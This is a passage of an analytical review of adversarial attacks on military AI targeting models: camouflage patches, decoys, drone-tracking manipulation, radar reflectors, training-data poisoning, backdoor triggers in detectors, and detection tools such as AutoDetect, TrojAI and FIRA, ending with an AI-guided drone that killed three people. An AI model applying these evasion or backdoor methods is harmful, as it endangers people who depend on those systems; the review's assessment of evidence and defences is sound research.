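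Hiding is the easiest aim to study, and it suits the vehicle's owner, who can paint it as they like. In one respect, though, hiding is harder than creating a decoy. A detector proposes many overlapping boxes for each object, so an attacker hiding a tank must suppress all of them in nearly every frame, whereas a decoy needs only one box above the threshold for long enough that the tracker picks it up.

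There is also some evidence that patterns can produce specific false labels. The classifier labeled the turtle as a weapon. When Thys and colleagues tried a version of their patch that lowered the "person" score, the detector sometimes reported a teddy bear instead, and the patch itself resembled one. Neither experiment involved a military model, and getting a classifier to mislabel a photographed turtle is very different from creating a false target on a battlefield.

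The third aim, making a weapon mistake friendly vehicles for enemy ones, has the least evidence. Alhajjar warns that an autonomous weapon might make this mistake in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a chapter written at the US Military Academy for a NATO air-power centre, but reports no experiment. An opponent would normally need physical access to the other side's vehicles, or at least to the ground beside them. But the attack could succeed even if the model doesn't judge allegiance. If a unit treats every tank in an area as hostile, making the model classify a friendly lorry as a tank would be enough.

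### Why an attack on one model can work on another

An attack computed on a surrogate can transfer to a weapon's model, even though two networks that start from different random weights end up with different weights. One explanation is that they learn the same patterns from similar data.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) took ordinary photographs, gave each one a wrong label, and altered it very slightly so that a trained network agreed with that label. A photograph that still looked like a dog to people might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network only on these apparently mislabelled pictures, and it did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

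The new network could only have learnt this from the tiny alterations, so those alterations must have contained patterns that help to tell cats from dogs, although people don't notice them. Networks trained for accuracy use any pattern that helps, including fragile ones that a small change can reverse. Two networks trained on similar pictures are likely to learn many of the same fragile patterns, so an attack that reverses those patterns will often work on both. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples may also have other causes.

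A newer account traces this vulnerability to how networks store concepts. They represent more concepts than they have independent internal dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, so concepts overlap and a change to one disturbs others. One common image classifier, for example, reads 1,000 categories from 512 numbers. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) reports that in small artificial networks, the share of attacks that transferred from one network to another rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of concepts became more similar, which happened when their training data was similar.

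The two explanations fit together fairly well. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) showed that in toy models, changing the amount of overlap changed how well the model resisted attack, and changing its resistance changed the overlap. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) suggests that models trained to resist attacks drop the fragile patterns, so they have fewer patterns to pack into the same space. But it still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open question.

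Attacks transfer between models much less reliably in practice than in the best synthetic tests. Thys and colleagues computed their patch on one detector, YOLOv2, and found that it did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, which has a completely different design. Secret training footage should therefore make a weapon's model harder to attack from outside. Models based on popular public detectors, such as the YOLOv5 model reportedly used in Russia's V2U drone, should be easier to attack, because an opponent can start from the same detector. An opponent who captures a copy of the weapon's model can compute the attack on it directly.

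### Misleading the control loop

A model can give the right label and still send a drone to the wrong place. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih et al., 2025) showed this with camera drones that follow a person and try to keep a constant distance. The drone's tracking network draws a box around the person in each frame. If the box gets smaller, the control software responds as if the person were moving away and moves the drone closer until the box returns to its original size.

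The attack is an umbrella with a computed pattern. When the person opens it towards the drone, the tracking network draws its box around a small part of the umbrella instead of the whole person. The drone then approaches, although the person hasn't moved. Simple camera geometry gives the distance at which it stops:

final distance = λ × r × starting distance

Here λ is the ratio of the umbrella's size to the person's, and r is the ratio of the box's size to the umbrella's in the image. If the umbrella is as large as the person and the box covers half the umbrella's length, a drone that started 12 metres away stops at 6. To bring the drone closer, the researchers simulated its approach step by step and designed a pattern that keeps shrinking the box as the drone gets nearer.

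The researchers first tested umbrellas against four tracking networks that they had full knowledge of. For safety, a person carried the drone, walking forward until the tracking box regained its original size. The drone came within half a metre in every trial with the shrinking pattern and in none without it. The researchers also counted how often the drone came within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, and reported 100% for all the networks. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the trials started between 6 and 12 metres away, so some began within range.

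They then flew three commercial drones ten times each, without access to the drones' software. The DJI Mini 4 Pro, starting at 12 metres, came within 9 metres in six flights and within 6 metres in three, but never crashed. The smaller DJI Neo and HoverAir, which follow from about 2 metres, crashed in six and eight flights. Only one of the umbrella designs worked on these drones. Its pattern looked somewhat like a standing person. It had also transferred best between the networks in the laboratory, but was less effective at pulling a drone in continuously.

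The network draws the wrong box, and the control software makes that error dangerous by treating the box's size as a measure of distance. Each movement the drone makes also changes the next picture, so one mistake leads to another. A classifier that recognised people better would not fix this, because the drone was following the right person all along. Xie and colleagues suspect that the two smaller drones lack checks on the tracking result that the larger one has.

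The experiment used consumer drones at short range, and its results apply only partly to weapons. An attack drone is meant to hit its target, so pulling it closer doesn't help the target, though a pattern that shifted the centre of the bounding box could in principle shift the drone's aim. A surveillance drone that keeps its distance is more exposed to this attack. If it came close enough to be caught with a net, the opponent would have it intact, along with any model stored on board.

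## Do these attacks work outside the laboratory?

In 2022 researchers at RAND, a US non-profit research organisation, put computed patches on a real Jeep and on the ground along its route. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues describe the test in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*. They drove the Jeep around a remote property with dense foliage, open desert and a few buildings, and filmed it from a drone flying at up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They knew everything about the three detectors they attacked, which is the best case for an attacker.

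Adding the patches to images by computer reduced detection to nearly zero on all three models. The real Jeep was much harder to hide. At about 100 feet (30 metres), the patches made two of the detectors box two separate parts of the Jeep instead of the whole vehicle. Above that height, the camera couldn't resolve the patterns clearly, and the patches stopped working. Even at 100 feet, they would have given the Jeep little protection, since an attack drone steering for either box would still have hit it.

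In the test, the patches stopped working above a certain height. The researchers published no success rate for the real Jeep, so the test doesn't show how often the patches worked below that height. They compared footage with and without the patches, but did not test plain patches of the same size. The detectors were also poorly suited to the scene. None had a "Jeep" class, two were trained on satellite images of built-up areas, and one often labelled the unpatched Jeep as a building.

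The 100-foot limit applies only to that camera and those patches. A longer lens would show the same pattern from farther away. Zhang and colleagues estimated that hiding something from distant surveillance aircraft would require patches at least the size of football fields, though a more powerful lens would reduce that size. The more general problem for the attacker is that a detector needs few pixels to recognise a vehicle by its outline but more to register a pattern on part of it, so at some distances the vehicle is still recognisable when the pattern no longer is.

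An attack drone passes through that range as it approaches its target. At 20 metres a second it covers the last 30 metres in 1.5 seconds, and by then its software may have been following the target for hundreds of metres. A pattern that appears so late has to make the software lose a target it is already tracking. The umbrella experiment with camera drones suggests this is possible at short range, though those drones were meant to keep their distance from the target.

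### One correct frame in a hundred

Zhang and colleagues also argue that even a nearly perfect patch would fail against video. If a patch fools the detector in 99% of frames, then at 30 frames a second the detector still identifies the vehicle correctly once every 3.3 seconds, which they consider enough for good software to follow it.

The arithmetic is right, but the 99% figure is hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that errors in successive frames are independent. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so errors tend to occur in consecutive frames. Suppose a drone circles a vehicle once a minute, and the pattern fails only when the camera is within a 3.6-degree wedge. The detector is still right in one frame out of 100, but all 18 correct frames in each circle arrive within 0.6 seconds, and the drone detects nothing for the other 59.4 seconds.

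Clustering can also help the drone. Many trackers ignore an object until the detector has found it in several frames in a row. If errors were independent from frame to frame, three correct frames in a row would occur only about once in nine hours of video. The run of 18 frames would meet that requirement immediately. A pattern that fails at one angle therefore protects the target for long periods, but allows a firm lock if the drone reaches that angle.

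Software could instead act on a single frame's detection, as the 3.3-second argument implies, but it would then act on false positives too. Over a village full of tractors and lorries, false positives could easily outnumber correct detections. The longest stretch without a detection would be a more useful measure of a pattern than its average success rate.

### Reflectors in a radar image

For radar, the RAND team ran only a simulation. Zhang and colleagues computed the echo of a one-foot-wide corner reflector, a metal shape whose faces meet at right angles so that it sends a radar pulse straight back and appears as a bright spot. They added the echo to radar images of military vehicles placed in larger scenes. They scored the detector by mean average precision, which measures how well a model finds vehicles and identifies their types on a scale from 0 to 100%.

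| Test images | Detection score |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle | 32% |
| Reflectors placed at random in the scene | 57% |
| A reflector on each vehicle, after retraining the model on such images | 56% |

The comparison with random placement shows that the reflectors did harm only when they sat on the vehicles.

Retraining worked because the model could learn from the vehicle's own echo, most of which was still in the image. But the test was easy, since the simulated reflector was always the same size and in the middle of the vehicle, and an opponent could vary the number, size and position of reflectors. The team did not test larger reflectors, which it expected could hide a whole scene. Peng and colleagues' simulation, in which a program chose the reflectors' properties, suggests that calculated arrangements are more effective than a fixed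 one, but neither experiment used real reflectors or a real radar.

Zhang and colleagues still considered reflectors a poor way to hide. Bright spots in a radar image usually mean something man-made, so they tend to prompt a closer look by camera or by a person.

### How much 21 failures can rule out

Shrestha and colleagues, whose printed decals hid neither of two model cars in 21 pairs of photographs, calculated how high the true success rate could be despite that result. If the decal works with probability p, the chance that it fails 21 times in a row is (1 − p)²¹. The largest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of such a run is:

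p = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133

The simulated success rate for views from nearly straight above was 12.1%, just below this limit. The photographs are therefore consistent both with a decal that fails completely in the real world and with one that works as well as it did in simulation. Three more failures would have excluded the simulated rate.

The formula also assumes 21 independent trials, but the pairs came from only seven camera positions. If each position counts as one trial, the limit rises to about 35%. The decal did succeed once, at a distance too short to count towards the 21, where the detector's confidence in the vehicle fell from 0.57 to 0.36. This agrees with the RAND result that patterns work close up and become less effective with height. Shrestha and colleagues warn against applying their limit to full-size vehicles outdoors.

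Their more important contribution is a comparison, made in the simulation, with an ordinary printed decal of the same size. The computed decal caused four detectors to lose between 2.9% and 6.8% of the vehicles they had found without it, and the ordinary one caused them to lose between 1.1% and 4.9%. Depending on the detector, putting any decal on the roof accounted for between about a third and nine tenths of the losses. One detector lost 5.3% with the computed decal and 4.9% with the ordinary one, so without the comparison the whole 5.3% would have seemed to come from the computed design.

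The share of the effect credited to the calculation also depends on which plain cover the computed decal is compared with. Against one model that marks which pixels belong to a vehicle, the computed decal succeeded on 12.7% of vehicles, a plain grey square of the same size on 8.2%, and the ordinary design on 0.1%. The calculation accounts for nearly all of the effect when the decal is compared with the ordinary design, but only about a third when it is compared with the square.

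### Wrapping a whole car or a whole person

A roof decal covers a small part of a vehicle and is visible only from above. Patterns that cover the entire surface have done much better in physical tests.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, covered a 1:18 scale model car with a printed film. They computed the film's pattern using four detectors of different designs at once, so that it would not depend on the weaknesses of any single one. The pattern succeeded 66% of the time against those four detectors, and 73% and 71% of the time against two groups of detectors not used in the calculation. These rates are about 10 percentage points lower than in their simulator. Unlike the decals, the pattern worked both after printing and against other detectors.

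An attack counted as successful in this test if the detector's confidence fell below 0.5. A weapon with a threshold of 0.3 would still report a car that scored 0.45. In the examples of successful attacks that Shrestha and colleagues show, the boxes that fell below the threshold still scored between 0.42 and 0.49. A slightly lower threshold would have kept them but also produced more false positives.

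In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested patterns on a 1:24 scale car. They photographed it from all sides, at two camera angles and under three kinds of lighting, and collected about 1,200 images for each pattern. The detector's average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for finding the car, was 0.91 for the bare car and 0.28 with their pattern. The detector scored between 0.33 and 0.83 on five competing patterns, two of them by teams that shared members with this one.

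The comparison acts as a rough control. One of the rival patterns also covered the car, and the detector still scored 0.83, so a strange pattern alone is not enough to hide a car. The comparison also shows that published methods differ widely, and a camouflage that fooled detectors in its original tests may barely work in someone else's. One rival pattern lost nearly all its protection in low light, where the detector scored 0.82, compared with 0.23 in normal light.

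*Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier test on another 1:24 scale car. The pattern was less effective in the real world than in simulation, and least effective when the camera was low. From low angles the camera could see the tyres, which had no pattern and made the car recognisable.

People are harder to cover than cars because clothing folds and bodies move. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) printed a pattern in military colours on a long-sleeved shirt and trousers, filmed one person wearing them from a drone, and ran five detectors on the video. They counted each frame in which a detector missed the person as a success, and judged the clothes effective across poses, angles and distances. They give the success rates for this physical test only in a graph, and report no footage of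 the same person in ordinary camouflage. Ordinary camouflage also lowers detection, so it is unclear from this test how much better the computed pattern is. In simulation, the pattern's success rate ranged from 40% to 96% across eight detectors. The rate for a second pattern, computed on a different detector, ranged from 14% to 79%.

### Why the results conflict

| Test | Object | Distance at full scale | Plain cover in the physical test? | Result |
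|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Patches on a real Jeep | Up to 120 m | No | No effect above about 30 m |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Decals on two model cars | 21–49 m | No, only in simulation | 0 successes in 21 pairs |
| Liu and colleagues | Fully covered model car | Not given | No | 66–73% success |
| Lou and colleagues | Fully covered model car | 5–12 m | No, but five rival patterns | Score fell from 0.91 to 0.28 |
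| Yan and colleagues | Printed clothes on one person | Not given | No | Rates shown only in a graph |

Distance explains part of the disagreement. Lou and colleagues photographed their model car from 20 to 50 centimetres away, which corresponds to 5 to 12 metres for a car 24 times larger. The RAND patches also worked when the drone was close, so the strong results on model cars don't contradict RAND's.

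A scale model reproduces the geometry of a distant view. A car 24 times smaller, seen from 24 times closer, covers the same number of pixels. But the model doesn't reproduce haze, vibration, a moving camera, mud, or the way sunlight reflects off a large painted panel. These effects would probably weaken a fine pattern more than they weaken a vehicle's outline.

Distance can also make an attack look more effective than it is. In the physical test by Liang and colleagues, detection of the camouflaged car fell as the camera moved away, which seems to be the opposite of what happened to the Jeep. They think the detector was probably getting worse at finding any car. Viewing angle caused a similar problem in their simulation, where the detector scored 98% on an undisguised car seen from ground level but only 45% from 60 degrees above. Their detectors were trained on COCO, a collection of everyday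 photographs that contains few cars seen from high above. A military model trained on drone footage would not have this weakness, so an attack that looks perfect from above in such a test may succeed largely because the detector already performs poorly from that angle.

The detector can matter as much as the pattern. Lou and colleagues ran their physical test only on YOLOv3, a 2018 detector that they had also used to compute the pattern. In simulation, the same pattern cut YOLOv3's score from 0.53 to 0.02, but the scores of two larger, newer models fell less, from 0.90 to 0.74 for DINO and from 0.94 to 0.67 for GLIP. A drone's onboard computer can't easily run models of that size, so small detectors remain relevant to weapons. But a result against YOLOv3 is weak evidence about any model that an army has since trained on its own footage.

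The results conflict partly because some patterns have to work more generally than others. Shrestha and colleagues computed a separate decal for each of 24 images, and each decal hid the vehicle in its own image. A single printable decal meant for every vehicle, height and position hid the vehicle in only 10 of the same 24 images. Pictures of a completely hidden vehicle may show a decal computed for that one image, but someone painting a real vehicle can only use the general kind.

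Attacks can also be sensitive to changes in colour. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) compared computed and random splinter-like camouflage patterns, in the same fixed colours, in simulated tests on clothing. The detector's score for people was 0.59 to 0.70 in the random patterns and 0.26 to 0.29 in the computed ones, so in this case the calculation, and not just the clothing, caused most of the drop. But when the researchers kept the computed shapes and changed the colours, most of the effect disappeared. Fading, dust and mud also change colours, though the study tested no printed clothes and makes no claim about hiding real people.

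In the same work, computing the pattern instead of using a random one made a large difference when the pattern was fitted to whole outfits, but little difference when it was pasted as a square patch onto people in ordinary photographs. With pasted patches, random patterns gave a score of 0.45 and computed ones between 0.39 and 0.42.

Finally, the studies had different aims. Liu, Lou, Liang and Yan each proposed a new method and tested it to show that it improved on earlier ones. The RAND team wanted to learn whether such attacks were practical. It reproduced many published attacks but failed with some others, and suspected, but did not show, that researchers had picked their best examples. The results fit this suspicion, since the studies that propose an attack report high success, while the two that mainly measure physical limits report little or none. There are exceptions, including one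 cited by Shrestha and colleagues, in which Du and colleagues installed patches on and around real cars and reported that the attack carried over to the physical world.

The evidence indicates that whole-surface patterns can fool common detectors at distances of several metres, at least on model vehicles under good conditions. Small patches on vehicle roofs do little at the heights from which most drones search. The largest gap in the evidence concerns full-size vehicles fully covered in such patterns and filmed from 50 to 500 metres. Testing this would require a detector trained for that view and an identical vehicle in ordinary camouflage for comparison.

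### Decoys, covers and smoke

An army can also hide a tank by throwing a net over it, parking it under trees or filling the area with smoke. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such ordinary methods are often cheaper, more practical and more effective than computed ones.

The researchers compared computed attacks with ordinary distortions most directly on sound. A model that identifies speakers from recordings was right 82% of the time on clean speech. Its accuracy fell to 70% with a computed change that people could not hear, 56% with ordinary static, and 32% with a slight reduction in the recording's sampling rate, which people also could not hear. The comparison somewhat favors the ordinary methods, because the computed attack was originally designed to fool a different kind of model, one that turns speech into text. The researchers also prefer ordinary methods for images, but they support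 this with argument rather than a similar test.

The argument is still a good one because covers and computed patterns work differently. A net or a cloud of smoke removes information from the picture, and no retraining can recover a shape the camera never recorded. A computed pattern leaves the information in place, so a person looking at the same picture can usually still see the vehicle. A better model could learn to detect it too, as the retrained radar detector did.

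Covers work without knowledge of the opponent's model, while a pattern may fail when the opponent changes models. But ordinary smoke drifts away within minutes, reveals that something is there, and does not block radar. A net that hides a tank from a camera may not hide a warm engine from an infrared sensor. The Ukrainian estimate that automatic targeting misses more than half of the targets on one front is informal, but it concerns camouflaged targets in combat.

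Decoys create false positives instead of false negatives. In a hypothetical example comparing decoys with hiding, an army has 50 tanks, and its opponent has 40 drones and a detector that finds 90% of the tanks. Each drone destroys whatever it attacks. Without deception, the detector flags 45 tanks and the drones destroy 40. If the army adds 50 decoys that the detector flags just as often, half of the 90 flagged objects are fake, and the drones destroy about 20 tanks. If it instead paints every tank with a pattern that halves the detection rate, the detector flags about 22 tanks and the drones destroy all of those, with 18 drones left over.

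In this example, the decoys save about as many tanks as a pattern that works half the time, and they also use up all of the opponent's drones. The pattern would have to work at the right distance, on an unknown model and in all weather, while a decoy only has to look like a tank. A wrecked tank towed into a field can serve as a decoy, and no amount of training on pictures will enable a model to distinguish it from a working tank that isn't moving.

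Zhang and colleagues point out that every decoy the opponent identifies becomes a training example, so cheap decoys of one design may soon stop working. Other sensors also help the opponent spot decoys, since a wooden tank has no warm engine and returns a weaker radar echo than a steel one unless its builders add a heater or reflectors.

When a model mistakes a patterned shed for a tank, a person checking its output can often see the error, but a good decoy is likely to fool the person as well. Tanks that the model misses usually go unchecked. Computed patterns are therefore most useful to an opponent when no person watches the video, as with a drone that selects its own targets.

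### Making a friendly vehicle look hostile

Shrestha, Liu, Lou, Liang, Yan and the RAND team all tried to hide objects from detection. None tried to make a model identify a friendly vehicle as hostile, and the RAND team explicitly left false positives to later work. Their results therefore provide no physical evidence on whether such an attack would work. Armies may have tested this without publishing the results.

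The most relevant published results on false labels are still close-range demonstrations on small objects, such as the printed turtle. Hiding a vehicle requires only that its score fall, while producing a false label requires the score for one particular class to rise above the threshold and stay there long enough to start an attack. Tests of hiding at drone heights had low success rates, which suggests that producing a false label would be difficult, but those tests did not measure it.

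A test would need a drone to film a friendly vehicle at realistic heights, first bare, then with an ordinary pattern, and then with a pattern computed to fool the detector. It would have to count how often each version receives a label that the weapon treats as a target. The bare vehicle is needed because detectors make such mistakes even without an attack. One of RAND's models often labeled the plain Jeep a building, so a pattern designed to make the Jeep look like a building would have seemed to work even if it had no effect.

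## Can a model be corrupted through its training data or updates?

Poisoning changes the model itself through the examples or updates it learns from, whereas evasion changes only what the model's sensor picks up. Crude poisoning mislabels many training images, which makes the model less accurate overall. A backdoor is a narrower form of poisoning in which the model behaves normally until a mark chosen by the attacker, called the trigger, appears, and then gives the attacker's intended answer.

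*Trojan Detection Evaluation*, by Majurski, Juba and colleagues, describes a traffic-sign model trained on data that includes a few added pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labelled "speed limit sign". Only the square distinguishes these pictures from ordinary stop signs, so the network can fit the false labels most easily by linking the square to "speed limit sign". The model still labels stop signs without a square correctly.

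A few mislabelled images can have a large effect because the loss is high when a network is confidently wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 training images show tanks with a painted mark and the false label "truck". A network that ignores the mark and gives "truck" a score of 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6 on each of them, or 460 in total. If the average loss on the other 9,900 images is 0.05, their total is 495. One per cent of the images therefore accounts for nearly half of the loss, and training pushes the weights strongly towards using the mark.

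An ordinary accuracy test misses this because its images don't carry the mark, so the corrupted model scores about as well as a clean one. Testing on images held out from the poisoned collection doesn't help, because the marked images there also have false labels and the model's wrong answers count as right. *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, a page from the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, describes how a model that separates soldiers from civilians by their fatigues could learn to label anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

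### Detectors are harder to poison than classifiers

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, describes early attacks on classifiers that added a small patch to a modest share of the training images and relabelled them. These attacks had very high success rates and did not reduce accuracy on normal images.

A detector proposes many boxes for each object, and an attack can leave the correct label on some of them. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier attack that altered only the training data. On everyday photographs, three detectors put the attacker's label on more than 99% of marked objects, but still found the true class on 45% to 76% of them. If a detector reported a tank as both a truck and a tank, the attack would not have hidden it.

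The attack worked much better when the researchers controlled the training process. They added a term to the loss that penalises the detector for recognising a marked object, and the detector then gave the correct label to at most about 3% of marked objects. A version that makes the detector miss objects entirely worked on at least 97%. In photographs of real traffic signs with a blue square physically attached, that version worked 60% to 85% of the time.

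YOLOv5 was an exception. Altering the data alone worked better for the attacker than the more elaborate method: the model gave the attacker's label to 82% of the real marked signs and the true label to only 22%. Russia's V2U drone reportedly runs a YOLOv5 model, though a result on traffic signs may not hold for vehicles.

Dunnett and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoors by briefly retraining the detectors on 50 or 100 clean images. In most cases the vanishing attack still succeeded more than 40% of the time.

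### Ways into a military model

Many developers start from public data and networks that someone else has already trained. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDetect*, a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, observe that this civilian practice is spreading to military work because building a detector without such material is very slow and sometimes impossible. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, calls the result a one-to-many risk, in which one poisoned public resource can reach every system built on it without the attacker entering a classified network. Pretrained weights look more dangerous than public data, since whoever trained them controlled the whole training process and light retraining may not remove anything they planted.

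Armies also train models on footage of the enemy, and the enemy can stage what is filmed. Liezenga and colleagues point out that an opponent could put marks on vehicles or buildings it expects the other side to film. But the opponent controls only the picture, so a person labelling the footage will still call a marked tank a tank. The more likely effect is that, if every tank in the footage has a mark, the network comes to rely on it and recognises tanks less well once it is gone. Decoys can do more harm, because a labeller who mistakes a wooden tank for a real one also adds a false label.

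A dishonest contractor hired to label training images can change the labels but usually not the images. Small Wars Journal (2026) lists outside labelling services and compromised model repositories among the routes into a training pipeline.

An attacker could also corrupt a model through its updates. Models need frequent retraining as the front moves, and each new version has to be sent from the developer to the drones. *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf) lists over-the-air updates, the supply chain and maintenance as points where an attacker could tamper with a military detector. The study concerns changes to the camera images, but the same access could let an attacker replace the weights without poisoning any training images. The paper describes a successful attack as generally unlikely because military systems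 have layers of security. That reasoning is more convincing for a guarded air base than for a workshop loading software onto thousands of cheap drones.

### The Dutch test on military vehicles

Liezenga and colleagues collected 1,456 public pictures containing 2,438 labelled civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They pasted a small coloured square into a share of the training pictures, changed the labels in those pictures to "military truck", and trained two detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv10, on the altered data. The table gives the attack's best result against YOLOv10 at each level of poisoning. The clean score is F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed objects and false detections.

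| Training pictures poisoned | Best attack success | Score on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95 |
| 20% | 10% | 88 |
| 30% | 39% | 80 |
| 40% | 50% | 69 |

The attack reached 52% against YOLOv3, again with 40% of the pictures poisoned. Any developer with a correctly labelled test set would notice the drop in the clean score.

The detectors also mislabelled pictures without the square as trucks, often as frequently as pictures with it. The false labels therefore probably caused most of the errors and the square had little effect, which makes this crude poisoning rather than a working backdoor. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that such attacks on detectors are underdeveloped. They worry more about subtler methods that already work on classifiers by altering the pictures slightly and leaving the labels correct. Their image collection is small and shows mostly ground-level views,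 so the result may not apply to drone footage.

The detection method AutoDetect checks the training pictures before a model is trained on them. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. Because the autoencoder was trained on ordinary photographs, it rebuilds ordinary scenes well and strange patterns badly. AutoDetect slides a small window over each picture, averages the rebuilding error inside it, and keeps the highest average. It flags the picture if that value is higher than the values for nearly all the pictures in a small trusted set. For the military collection, 99 trusted pictures were enough.

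AutoDetect scored 0.941 on the military pictures, meaning it rated a random poisoned picture as more suspicious than a random clean one 94% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the best of the other methods tested on the same pictures scored 0.902.

False alarms matter less here than in a weapon, because a person can dismiss each one with a quick look. Suppose 100 pictures in a collection of 10,000 are poisoned, and the method catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. A person then has to check 590 pictures instead of 10,000, and those 590 include 95 of the 100 poisoned ones.

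On everyday photographs, the method did no better than guessing when the mark was 10 or 15 pixels wide and the window was 25. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small marks matter, but in their test the 10-pixel mark produced the 39% in the table. They pasted in every mark digitally and did not test whether removing the flagged pictures repairs the model. The method would probably also miss a trigger that belongs in the scene. *DETOUR* (2026) used an ordinary mug as a trigger for object detectors, and *CIS-BA* (2025) describes earlier work with a T-shirt.

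### Searching the model for a trigger

A buyer who receives only a finished model has no training pictures to inspect. In 2019 IARPA announced TrojAI, a programme in which outside teams received a mix of clean and backdoored models and had to tell them apart. *Trojan force* (Sawers, 2026) describes the two main approaches. Weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights, is fast but becomes less effective as models get larger and more complex. Trigger inversion feeds the model many inputs and works backwards to the pattern that sets off the hidden behaviour. It did better on larger models but needs far more computing power. The networks on small drones are tiny by current standards, so weight analysis may still be useful for them.

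*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, 2026) also covers "natural" Trojans, which nobody planted. They arise when a model relies on a shortcut, such as the background, and an opponent who discovers the shortcut can use it like a backdoor. A trigger found by a scanner is therefore a weakness, but it doesn't prove that anyone sabotaged the model.

Sawers says that removing a backdoor without harming the model's normal performance is still an unsolved problem. Reese told AFCEA, a US military communications association, that training a smaller model to imitate the original removes some triggers fairly reliably.

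### Drones that keep learning in flight

Some experimental drones keep adjusting their model's weights during a mission, which is called online learning. *FIRA* (Huang, Oygenblik et al., USENIX Security 2026) studies how an opponent could exploit this and how investigators could detect the attack afterwards.

In the main scenario, a drone follows enemy tanks. Once its model has detected a tank, the drone uses the model's own predictions as labels for new camera frames and retrains the model on them in batches of 32. Without tampering with the drone's software or labels, the enemy puts a distinctive mark on its tanks, and batch by batch the model learns to follow tanks that have the mark. When the enemy removes the mark, the model no longer recognises the tank, and the drone hovers in place, where the enemy can shoot it down or capture it.

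The measurements only partly support this account. After the poisoning, the drone's model still scored 100% on clean test images, and the attack succeeded 96% of the time. This suggests that the model had learned to respond to the mark, but if it had also stopped recognising unmarked tanks, its score on clean images should have fallen.

Investigators normally have only the model as it was before take-off, because the drone's radio link is too slow to send back every update. FIRA is a tool that sends back the most useful part. Before the flight, it ranks groups of neurons by how much they contribute to each of the model's answers. During the flight, the drone transmits new weights for the top-ranked groups, along with a record of what its other software is doing. After a crash, FIRA traces the abnormal motor command back to see whether the model caused it. It then inserts the new weights into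 the pre-flight copy and scans it for backdoors.

Huang and colleagues report that sending 5% of the neuron groups was enough to detect the poisoning, though their main results start at 70 of the 960 groups in one layer, or 7%. With 70 groups, the attack worked on the ground copy only 11% of the time in the tank scenario, but the scanner still found the backdoor. Sending more groups did not always help. In one tank case, the scanner succeeded with about 70 groups and about 150 but failed with about 100, apparently because the extra groups behaved normally and masked the poisoned ones.

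The transfer time is also uncertain. The paper reports 1.8 seconds over the slowest link tested, but the sizes it gives put 70 groups at about 3.2 megabits, which would take 32 seconds. If the longer figure is right, a drone lost soon after a bad update might not finish the transfer in time.

FIRA identified the cause in 46 of 48 simulated crashes (95.8%), all of which were caused by a poisoned model. A tool that attributed every crash to the model would have scored 100%, so the figure doesn't show how often FIRA would wrongly attribute a crash caused by wind or a dead battery to a sound model. FIRA also reported which labels the attack had corrupted, and it found all of them in 35 cases. The study assumes that nobody jams the radio link, which is a risky assumption for an attack drone.

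### Poisoning compared with evasion

| | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The scene in front of the sensor; knowledge of the model helps | Training pictures, labels, weights or updates |
| Timing | During the encounter | Usually weeks or months earlier; during the mission if the drone learns in flight |
| Reach | Whatever carries the pattern, against models with the same weakness | Every weapon that runs the poisoned model |
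| Discovery | People can often see the pattern | Crude poisoning lowers test scores; a backdoor can stay hidden until the trigger appears |

A backdoor still needs its trigger to be visible to the camera, so distance, dirt and bad angles limit it too. But the attacker trains the model to respond to the trigger and so doesn't have to search for an existing weakness. The attacker usually can't check whether the poisoning worked, and the next round of training on clean data may weaken the backdoor. Poisoning a public dataset can also harm the attacker's own side if its developers use the same data.

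Governments have reason to consider data poisoning. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) argues that the United States should covertly poison the training data of its adversaries' military AI.

No confirmed case of a poisoned model in a fielded weapon is public. Hershkovitz's four main examples are a Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted in 2016, tampering with Wikipedia and a large public image collection, a Russian-linked propaganda network, and a study of drug-dosing models. This is weak evidence that no weapon has been affected, because an untriggered backdoor causes no visible error, and the error from a triggered one may look like an ordinary miss. Armies are also poorly equipped to detect poisoning. Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that effective techniques for assessing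 AI-enabled systems already in service are lacking, and that the US defence research agency DARPA awarded BAE Systems $3.9 million to develop them.

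## How can a model be taken from a captured weapon or copied?

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. It hit an apartment building on the way and exploded, killing three people. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station. According to Ukrainian officials and drone experts, it then picked its own aim point, most likely propane tanks.

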